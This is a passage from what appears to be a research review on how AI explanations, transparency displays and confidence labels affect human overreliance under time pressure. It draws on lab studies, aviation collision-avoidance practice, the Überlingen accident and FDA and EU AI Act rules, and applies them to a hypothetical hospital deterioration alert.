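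One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw the words that had most influenced it highlighted in the review, and a third saw a short written justification from ChatGPT. In some rounds, participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. Other rounds had no time limit, but each wrong answer cost participants 80 cents.

Haduong and Smith tracked how often people corrected their own mistakes when the AI was right, and how often they kept their own right answers when the AI was wrong. Without a time limit, written justifications improved both rates. The time limit lowered both rates for people who had highlights or written justifications, most of all for those with written justifications. These people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Greater trust in the AI doesn't explain the drop, because it would have led them to correct more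 of their own mistakes. One participant said of the timed rounds, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

With the 80-cent penalty, people shown highlighted words corrected more of their mistakes and kept just as many of their right answers, while people shown written justifications did worse at both. Participants took about 40% longer over their first answers. So pressure can make people more careful as well as more hasty, and an explanation that helps under one kind of pressure may not help under another. However, the statistics are fairly weak because Haduong and Smith did not correct their p-values for the large number of comparisons.

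For the written justifications, Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT the verdict and asked it to explain why the review deserved it. ChatGPT could have justified the opposite verdict just as fluently, so even a participant with unlimited time could not have used the text to work out whether the verdict was right. In the alien puzzles, participants could check the aid's reason against rules on the same screen. But an acceptable medicine would pass that check, so a hurried person who stopped there would never find the better one.

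The vehicle task is checkable because students could compare the aid's bar chart with the map. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested it with limits of 25 and 12 seconds per mission. Correct decisions with the aid had taken about 11 seconds in the earlier experiment with this kind of task, so the 12-second limit probably left many students very little time to spare. Students used the aid's advice less accurately with 12 seconds and found the work more demanding. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped but did not eliminate the harm from time pressure.

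This is mildly encouraging for designers, because the extra information still had some use at 12 seconds, whereas the written justifications in the hotel task became more or less useless. But the experiment also suggests that a clearer screen will not make up for what a nurse loses by being rushed, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to spend money on the screen or on a second response nurse.

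In both the alien and hotel experiments, people also hurried more than they had to, averaging 41 seconds on puzzles with a recommended limit of 60 and about 20 seconds on reviews with a limit of 30. A visible countdown seems to make people rush more than the deadline requires. A nurse with 90 seconds may be better off with a screen that shows the time of the last reading than one that shows a countdown.

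Even people with no deadline may barely look at an explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. They took less than five seconds over the final answer in 44.8% of cases. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the plainly wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. A few may have read it and refused, but it is unlikely that most did.

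Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, almost matching the AI's own 73%, and quick final answers were at least as accurate as slow ones, so participants were not simply careless. They mostly saved time when they saw no reason to take longer. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they took about half as long as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction appeared in a round where the AI had agreed with everyone.

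Paying less attention to the explanation when the AI agrees is a sensible way to save time, but people can then miss mistakes they share with the AI. People were wrong at first in about 35% of cases and the AI in about 27%. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about 9% of the time, and with only two options they would then agree. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a paper by pathology researchers, calls this "false confirmation" and suggests that time pressure may make it worse.

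A nurse who already suspects an infection will probably skip the explanation on an infection alert. If the alert is based on a six-hour-old blood pressure reading, the note about the reading's age has to be next to the recommendation, because the nurse would probably miss it inside the explanation.

### People who overrely more than others

Averages hide large differences in how people use AI advice. In the alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted flawed advice. A person's group in the first half of the shift predicted their group in the second half, with or without timers. The people who overrelied less scored higher than both the aid alone and people without an aid, but those who overrelied more did not outscore both.

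Some of that difference follows by definition, since people who reject bad advice will tend to score higher. But when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten, the pattern largely held.

Among hurried people in the mixed group, habitual overreliers seemed to need a different display from the others. Overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory and covered a fraction of the participants, so the 15-point gain might shrink in a new experiment.

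In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave people some wrong recommendations and recorded who accepted them. People's responses to two well-chosen wrong recommendations predicted whether they would overrely for the rest of the shift with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers adapted the assistance after those two recommendations. For example, the system was meant to hide recommendations from overreliers when the AI was uncertain. Overreliers' accuracy improved, and the others did about as well as before.

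Participants who overrelied on AI reported less effort and less pressure than the others. If the same is true on a hospital ward, asking staff whether they feel rushed would miss the people who most need to slow down, and might instead identify those who are checking the advice properly.

It is less clear how permanent overreliance is. In the earlier experiment, personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly, and the 2025 work treats it as something that may change with the task and the day. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) studied laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and found that their reliance on an AI depended strongly on how much they trusted it at the start of each interaction. The pathologists with more years of experience relied on the AI less. A label based on one morning's puzzles could therefore be wrong once someone changes wards, or after a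 week in which the model makes several obvious mistakes.

A hospital cannot test whether nurses follow wrong alerts by sending the response nurse to healthy patients. It could run the test in a simulator with invented records, and repeat it whenever the model changes. Staff should know that such tests happen and what the results are for. Nurses who think the hospital is rating them may start rejecting good alerts to look careful.

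## Deciding whether to explain before, during or after the decision

People in a hurry still got some use out of a reason they could check against the screen in front of them, but not out of one they couldn't check. This suggests that an explanation helps at the moment of decision only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task unaided and can be done in the time available.

An explanation that fails the test may still be useful at another time. Airline pilots learn in training why their collision avoidance system gives the commands it does, but they get only the command in flight.

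### Checking has to cost less than doing

In most earlier experiments, people accepted at least as much wrong advice with an explanation as without one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022; journal version April 2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, whereas other researchers had blamed biases or blind trust. The explanations in those experiments saved hardly any effort. Reading an AI's argument about a passage, for example, takes about as much work as reading the passage. In the alien puzzles that Lage and colleagues used, checking a recommendation took even longer than choosing one.

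Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake. The drawn route had no clear effect on overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

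Writing the same route out as directions ("left, left, up, right") did not help at any maze size, although it gave the same information. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents rather than one cent. In the version that made errors most obvious, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. A real aid could hardly do this, because a system that could detect where it had gone wrong would correct its answer. The mazes also had no deadline, so they test only the first half of the rule.

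*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, which an accurate account of the AI's reasoning usually doesn't do. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, including one with an aid for treating sepsis. The remaining three showed a gain, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

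The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, already knowing the results. The five successes also came from mazes, quizzes and other tasks with a definite right answer, which are rare on a hospital ward.

Some checks can prove a claim but not disprove it. A legal route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, but a route through a wall does not prove that no other route exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is not enough to answer it, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to all three. Similarly, the nurse in the invented hospital can use a graph to confirm that the patient's breathing rate rose from 16 to 24, but not that the patient is getting worse, since the patient may have just walked back from the bathroom. The graph is still worth checking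 because it could reveal a loose sensor.

Finding out that advice is wrong also takes time, because the person may then have to do the task from the start. Suppose the task takes *d* seconds unaided, the check takes *c* seconds, and the aid is right a share *a* of the time. Someone who checks first and starts again whenever the check fails will need, on average,

c + (1 − a) × d

seconds. That is less than *d* only if *c* is less than *a* × *d*. In the alien puzzles that Swaroop and colleagues ran, people working alone without timers took 86 seconds, and the aid named the best medicine 60% of the time. A check would have had to take less than about 52 seconds to save any time. With an aid that was right one time in ten, it would have had to take less than nine. If the deadline has to hold every time, the designer needs to allow for *c* + *d*, the time a person takes when the check fails.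 The nurse has it easier, because the choice is only whether to go, and rejecting the advice settles it.

People may skip even an easy check. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, most participants predicting student dropouts missed an instruction hidden in the explanation.

### Four possible outcomes

A designer can build the test into a short procedure, asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

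| Question | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there too little time for a person to respond reliably, and would a needless automatic action do less harm than a late response? | Act automatically | A plant shutdown system |
| Can the person check a reason for less than the cost of doing the task, within the time budget? | Give advice with that reason | "Breathing rate up from 16 to 24", beside the graph |
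| Is the aid much more reliable than a hurried person, in the conditions where people will use it? | Give an instruction with no reason | "Climb, climb" |
| None of these | Leave the decision to the person, and explain the aid in training and review | A risk score of middling accuracy that nobody can check in 90 seconds |

Automatic action doesn't have to be dramatic. Sending every flagged bag at an airport to a second search counts too.

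The response nurse might need five seconds to look at a breathing-rate graph, but several minutes to read the whole record. The graph fits the 15 seconds available, so the alert should give breathing rate as its reason. The message "her readings resemble those of 40 patients who deteriorated" would take too long to check, because the nurse would have to open other patients' records. It could be a good example for a training session, where a doctor could go through a few of the 40 cases.

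For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters little whether the reason describes how the AI reached its answer, as long as people can check it. Even if the model flagged the woman mainly because of a blood test, her breathing rate would still be worth checking. But a nurse who sees only reasons like this will get a false idea of how the model works, and so of when it is likely to fail. Training and review are the places to correct this. They matter even more when the system acts automatically or gives bare instructions, because people then don't see the reasons at the time.

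### Five seconds to start climbing

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives airline pilots instructions without explaining them. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report altitude. When another aircraft may come too close, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic", typically 20 to 48 seconds before the two would be closest. The pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready for a command, but must not manoeuvre. If the danger continues, they hear a command such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, and their instruments show how fast to climb.

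Pilots should begin to respond to a collision-avoidance command within five seconds, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They have two and a half seconds if the command reverses or strengthens an earlier one. Just reading a 25-word reason would use up the time allowed.

Even if pilots were given a reason, they could not reliably check it. The traffic display can be wrong by up to 30 degrees about the other aircraft's direction, and it usually doesn't show which aircraft it is or where it is heading. The aircraft a pilot sees out of the window may not be the one on the display. EUROCONTROL therefore says that pilots cannot tell at the time whether a command is unnecessary, and must follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

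Pilots learn beforehand why they should follow collision-avoidance commands. The most important reason is that when both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". A pilot who does the opposite may steer into the path of the other aircraft as its crew follows their own command. Crews on short and medium routes get a command only about once in 3,000 flights, so they need regular training to remember this.

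Explanation continues after the flight. EUROCONTROL publishes bulletins that go through real encounters and the mistakes crews made in them. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, have also produced a guide to using recorded flight data to judge how well pilots complied.

Pilots comply less often than such firm rules might suggest. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how aircraft responded to the first command. Eight seconds later, pilots were following 55% of the commands correctly. In the other cases, they responded too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. Omitting the explanation saves time, but it does not guarantee that people will follow the command.

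Airbus has partly automated the task. On many of its aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it, and EUROCONTROL rates the result as equal to or better than flying by hand. In September 2021, about a third of A320 family and A330 aircraft were flying with this function.

### When someone contradicts the command

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

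| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Air traffic controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: "Climb, climb". The crew starts to descend | TCAS: "Descend, descend" |
| 34 | | The crew starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
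| 22 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying pulled back on the controls for a moment, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller, working alone at two workstations, did not know about either TCAS command. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was on their left.

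Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision, which happened at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, and if the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed below. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed TCAS while the other obeyed the controller. TCAS can reverse its commands in some encounters, but BFU found that this one did not meet the conditions.

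The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS command as the immediate causes. It also blamed the rules. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control and keeping watch through the window as the most important protection, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots to use their "best judgement". ICAO had published a clear warning against manoeuvring opposite to a command, but in a volume made up mostly of technical specifications.

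A reason on the screen might not have helped the Tupolev crew much. They already knew another aircraft was close, and they had two firm instructions to choose between. They needed a settled rule about which one to follow, and they needed to know that the other crew was probably hearing the opposite command. BFU concluded that the only acceptable response to a TCAS command is to follow it at once and tell the controller. Pilots must now follow the command even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, and once they report it, the controller must not try to change their flight path.

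A hospital that gives instructions without explanations needs a similar rule. Suppose the screen sends the response nurse to bed 12 while a doctor on the phone says to stay at bed 4. The hospital should decide beforehand whose instruction the nurse follows. The doctor's would usually be the better choice, because doctors can know things about both patients that the model has no access to, whereas the controller over Überlingen had less information than TCAS.

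### What a bare command takes away

A person who gets a command without a reason loses the chance to catch the system's mistakes, and TCAS makes some. In rare cases it has treated the pilot's own aircraft as an intruder and issued a command to avoid it. Transponders that engineers are testing on the ground can also make it warn of aircraft that aren't there. Pilots follow such commands, sometimes moving far from their assigned altitude, because they have no way to tell that the commands are false.

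Defenders of bare commands can reply that the deadline had already removed that chance. If a proper check takes longer than the time available, a person who overrides the system is mostly guessing. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging a decision to accept advice by its outcome and judging it by whether the aid was more likely than the person to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. In the X-ray experiments, people who could override a highly reliable aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

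This reply holds only if the aid is that much better in the conditions where people use it. Every TCAS unit of a given version follows the same published logic, and organisations like EUROCONTROL have monitored its commands for years. The invented hospital's model has no such record. Suppose it caught 12 of the 16 deteriorating patients and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 384, which is about 19 patients. About six in ten alerts would be false, so a nurse told to obey every alert would make most of the resulting visits to patients who didn't need one.

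Pilots also make a few exceptions to TCAS commands. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take priority, and each has its own distinct alarm. Exceptions like these are a good way to let people catch some errors without having to make a judgement in five seconds, though they cover only the errors that designers foresaw. A hospital could likewise tell nurses to ignore an instruction if the patient has already left for the operating theatre.

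Other errors come to light only afterwards, if at all. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists faults found in the previous version after it entered service. Some pilots had unintentionally done the opposite of what the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" required, and the logic for reversing commands had flaws. The new version replaces the "Adjust" command with "Level off, level off". The pilots in those encounters could not have diagnosed the problem in the air, so a system that gives commands without explanations needs someone with time to study the recordings.

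### What regulators make of short decision times

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. It is harder to say how this condition applies when a decision is urgent, and the FDA has changed its explanation.

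Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed Criterion 3, which concerns software that supports a professional's judgement. The revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026, replacing the version of 6 January), moves time pressure to Criterion 4, which concerns independent review. The FDA now says that a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation if the software is for time-critical decisions.

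The practical effect is small. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), judges that the FDA's overall approach to such software is unchanged and notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". The limit may be far from 90 seconds. The consultancy Hardian Health points to an example in the guidance where software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device. An article in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that at least one passage in the guidance still ties time pressure to Criterion 3, perhaps by oversight.

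The invented hospital's alert would therefore very probably be a device, however good its explanation. It would be allowed if the developer satisfied the FDA's requirements for devices. (The section on provenance covers US rules on documenting clinical models.) The FDA's reasoning resembles the test of whether a check fits the time budget, but the FDA starts from the type of decision, whereas a designer can measure how long a particular check takes. A graph that a nurse can check in five seconds allows more independent review than a 20-page description of the model, though neither would settle the software's legal status.

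The EU's AI Act addresses some of the same issues for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and when it may create risks. Much of this explanation comes before the decision, and a hospital could pass it on through training.

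Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it in use can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", with no minimum time for a decision. A three-second decision could formally comply because the screen has a "reject" button, even if nobody has time to find a reason to press it. Requiring staff to always obey an unexplained instruction from the system may conflict with the right to disregard its output, although an organisation could argue that a short list of exceptions is proportionate.

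Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone systems, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. A control-room aid for a power grid would probably fall under the earlier date, and a hospital alert that counts as a medical device under the later one.

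## Choosing which information to show

A designer who puts a reason on the alert still has to decide what else to show with it. The nurse in the hypothetical hospital has about 15 seconds for an explanation, far too little time to read the model's inputs, their weights, its predictions and its past accuracy.

### One line for each level

The best-known framework for sorting this material is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Transparency means how much of a system's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes its display shows. The model has three levels, and each could become one line on the nurse's screen:

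| Level | What the display shows | Line on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and plans | What the aid is trying to do, its current state, and the action it proposes | "See the patient in bed 12 now" |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it proposes that action, and which constraints it took into account | "Breathing rate up from 16 to 24 since this morning" |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What it expects to happen, how likely that is, and how uncertain the forecast is | "4 in 10 patients flagged like this get worse by tonight" |

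The three lines come to 28 words, or about seven seconds of reading, which leaves eight seconds for a look at the breathing-rate graph.

Chen and colleagues borrowed the three-part structure from Endsley, whose levels describe a person's understanding of a situation. The SAT levels describe what a display shows about an aid, so a nurse could read all three lines, understand the proposal, and still not know that the patient's blood pressure had fallen. The SAT levels also don't have to build on one another, which is why Chen and colleagues think a hurried operator might do without the reasoning.

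More transparency may not always produce more trust, because people who can see that an aid is unreliable should trust it less. So a hospital that chose between displays by asking staff which one they trusted more could easily choose the worse one.

The SAT model helps a designer notice that a kind of information is missing, but it gives no guidance on how much of each kind to include. An AI model with 60 inputs has 60 possible reasons at level 2 alone. To choose among them, the designer needs evidence about how each addition affects people's decisions.

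### What reasoning and projections change

The most detailed evidence comes from the vehicle task. Tatasciore and colleagues built its two displays around the SAT levels. The simpler one, roughly level 1, was a table with larger rows for the factors the Recommender weighted more heavily. The fuller one added levels 2 and 3. It marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on travel time, fuel use and visibility to others, and included a bar chart for each factor. A symbol above a bar showed any condition, such as rain, that the Recommender had taken into account, and the amount added or subtracted for it.

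When the advice was wrong, the Recommender had either missed a condition, so the symbol was absent, or miscalculated its effect, so the symbol appeared with the wrong number. A tenth of the correct recommendations also contained a mistake, but one too small to change the answer. Students who spotted an error therefore had to judge whether it changed the answer before rejecting the advice.

Each student completed 100 missions with each display. These are the results for the 64 students, out of 131, who saw no confidence labels:

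| | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Students decided faster with the fuller display and found the work slightly easier, probably because the charts showed the results of sums they would otherwise have done in their heads. But they caught no more of the Recommender's mistakes, even though the charts contained evidence of them.

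Signal detection theory helps to explain this by separating two things. One, written d′, is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The other, written c, is how far the person leans towards accepting advice in general, and it is negative for someone who tends to accept. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

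where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. With the fuller display, d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18, so students did get better at telling good advice from bad. But c also moved from −0.23 to −0.40, so they agreed more. On right advice the two changes both pushed the hit rate up, while on wrong advice they cancelled out.

The group averages allow a rough estimate of how the extra agreement affected the students' decisions. If the students had improved just as much at telling right advice from wrong without becoming more inclined to agree, they would have accepted about 89% of right advice and rejected about 77% of wrong advice. In 100 missions, they would have caught one more mistake and wrongly rejected two more good recommendations than they did.

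So the extra agreement was reasonable. When three recommendations in four are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value of c is ln(⅓) ÷ d′, or about −0.5 here, and the students did not lean that far toward accepting. If wrongly accepting a recommendation is worse than wrongly rejecting one, as it might be with drug doses, the same shift could do real harm.

The layout may have encouraged agreement too. The display put a green border around the vehicle that the Recommender rated better on each factor, and the border looked just as neat when the rating was wrong. A missed condition appeared as an empty space above a bar, which is much harder to notice than a symbol.

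### How well the result holds up

Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments with this kind of task. On average, the fuller display raised the hit rate and d′, shortened decisions, lowered workload and increased agreement, but did not reliably change the correct rejection rate. Research in other fields has found similar effects. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a study of ship collision avoidance, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and made people depend more on the automation.

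In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), people could check an aid's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. When the display was more transparent, they used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time, but it is a benefit only if the advice that people stopped checking was good.

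How much a fuller display helps may depend heavily on how reliable people think the aid is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), from the same laboratory as the vehicle studies, participants were told before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when they expected a less reliable aid, but not when they expected a highly reliable one. People who expect few errors probably don't look for them. A display that reveals mistakes may therefore help least with the most reliable aids, because mistakes are rare and staff have stopped expecting them.

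Most of these participants were students, who had no expertise to compare with the aid's. Experiments with professionals broadly support transparency, but they also show its drawbacks. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret a system that steers a vessel away from collisions and groundings. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with displays at four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs they showed.

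Van de Merwe and colleagues found that more transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. In complex traffic, it also kept their understanding of the system's reasoning from declining. But when the display included the reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. The researchers therefore advise caution about using such displays where time is critical.

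That seems to contradict the vehicle task, where people with more information were faster. The difference is probably that the charts spared the students some arithmetic in choosing a vehicle, while the navigators had to understand the system, so its reasoning was one more thing to take in. The nurse is in a similar position to the navigators if the alert lists reasons to interpret, and to the students if it shows a trend the nurse would otherwise have to look up in the record.

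In a related experiment, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*) found that adding layers of information did not improve every level of situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but tended to become passive in their decisions.

In nuclear control rooms, the benefit of making automation visible depended on what the automation did. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale plant simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when they could see the automation inside individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and reported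 on its own displays, and the benefit did not recur.

The results may have differed because a crew can take in an interlock's simple state at a glance, whereas a procedure unfolds over many steps. Skraaning and Jamieson warn developers not to assume that the benefit extends to software agents. An alert about one patient is more like an interlock, but a system that ordered tests, adjusted fluids and booked a bed would be more like a procedure.

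### Why confidence labels did not help

Many displays show how confident the aid is, which the SAT model places at level 3. In the vehicle experiment, 67 of the students also saw a label stating that the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Tatasciore and colleagues told them that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. In each 100 missions:

| Label | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
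|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly confident" | 45 | 5 | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 30 | 20 | 87% | 74% |

The students clearly used the labels. On "highly confident" missions, they agreed with the advice more often, decided in 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0, and reported less workload. But the labels didn't help them tell whether a particular recommendation was right, since d′ was about the same for both labels. The labels only shifted the threshold at which students accepted advice, with c moving from −0.23 to −0.53.

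The table adds up to about 85 good decisions in 100 missions for students who saw labels, compared with about 84 for students who saw none, and the experiment found no clear difference. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected "somewhat confident" to prompt a closer look at the charts, but the charts helped about as much with labels as without.

On the "highly confident" missions, students made about 44 good decisions out of 50, one fewer than if they had accepted everything unread. Checking was worthwhile on the "somewhat confident" missions, where they made about 41 good decisions, compared with 30 if they had accepted everything. Someone short of time could reasonably accept the highly confident advice unread and check only the rest, but they would then accept all five of the highly confident mistakes.

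Labels seem to work better when they change what a person ought to do. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which an aid advised pilots on dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence followed bad advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some always rejected low-confidence advice, which worked well because that advice was usually wrong, but would have worked badly if it had been right 60% of the time.

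If the hospital considers a missed deterioration nine times as bad as a wasted visit, the nurse should go whenever the chance of deterioration is above 10%. An alert that shows either 90% or 60% would never change the decision, but one that shows either 30% or 5% often would.

The aid calculates its confidence from the same inputs as its advice, so if it has no access to an important fact, the confidence figure will not reflect that fact either. Staff may then be most inclined to agree with the advice when they should not. Confidence labels may be more useful when people have other work to attend to, as in some earlier experiments on graded alarms.

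### When extra information makes people check less

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed the first five studies to compare levels of transparency. In one, by Mercado and colleagues, showing operators the aid's reasoning raised their hit rate by about 11 percentage points, to 87%. Also showing its uncertainty, in sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", raised it by only two more points. Such a sentence doesn't help the operator choose a plan, because it leaves open whether the fog favours the other one.

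Extra information can also cancel the benefit of giving a reason. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, asked participants to guide a three-vehicle convoy with help from RoboLeader, a program that sometimes suggested a new route. One group saw only "Change to convoy path recommended". Another group also saw a reason, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog". A third group saw both, plus the time of the report.

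In the first experiment, the map showed events on the current route but none on the suggested one. People who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the recommendation, but those who also saw the time of the report became complacent again. In the second experiment, the map showed events on both routes. Showing the reason then made little difference. Showing the time of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, and people who saw the time decided faster.

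Wright attributes this to ambiguity. A participant who learned that a report of fog was an hour old still didn't know whether the fog had cleared and had no good way to find out, so it was easiest to follow RoboLeader. This complicates the recommendation in later sections to tell the nurse how old a reading is. Designers should probably still show the age, but explain what it means, as in "blood pressure 6 hours old, normally hourly".

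Comparing the two experiments, Wright found that people with the more complete map rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions, whatever the display showed about its reasoning. They rejected good suggestions as well as bad ones, so rejecting more was not always better. Still, facts about the situation gave people an independent basis for disagreeing, which an explanation of RoboLeader's reasoning could not fully replace. The last few hours of vital signs would give the nurse the same kind of basis for disagreeing.

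### Information with and without a recommendation

Some researchers argue for leaving out the recommendation so that people use the information to make up their own minds. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students in the vehicle task. One group saw no charts, another saw charts of the final scores, and a third saw charts that also showed how the system had calculated each score. Everyone did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, and had up to 60 seconds per mission.

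Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. In separate comparisons, the charts improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with them, but a direct test found no clear sign that their benefit depended on the recommendation.

After each mission, students who saw charts also had three seconds to decide whether the charts contained an error. They answered correctly 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. Leaving out the recommendation made students slightly better at spotting errors but lowered their share of correct choices by about four points.

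The charts slowed correct decisions, which took 14.2 seconds without charts, 19.9 with charts showing only final scores, and 15.7 with charts that also showed the calculation. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols on the most detailed charts for the smaller delay. Another likely reason is that students who could see the calculation could check a single step instead of recalculating a score they doubted. In the hospital, the nurse might take longer to deal with "Circulation score 7" than with the wordier "Circulation score 7: blood pressure 92, pulse 118".

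These students caught most of the errors in the charts, since roughly a third of missions contained one and always answering "accurate" would have scored only about two-thirds. They had more time than in the earlier experiment, and a question about errors followed every mission. Asking the nurse a similar question might encourage the same habit of checking, though it would take seconds and the nurse could soon start answering by reflex.

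### Letting people choose their own detail

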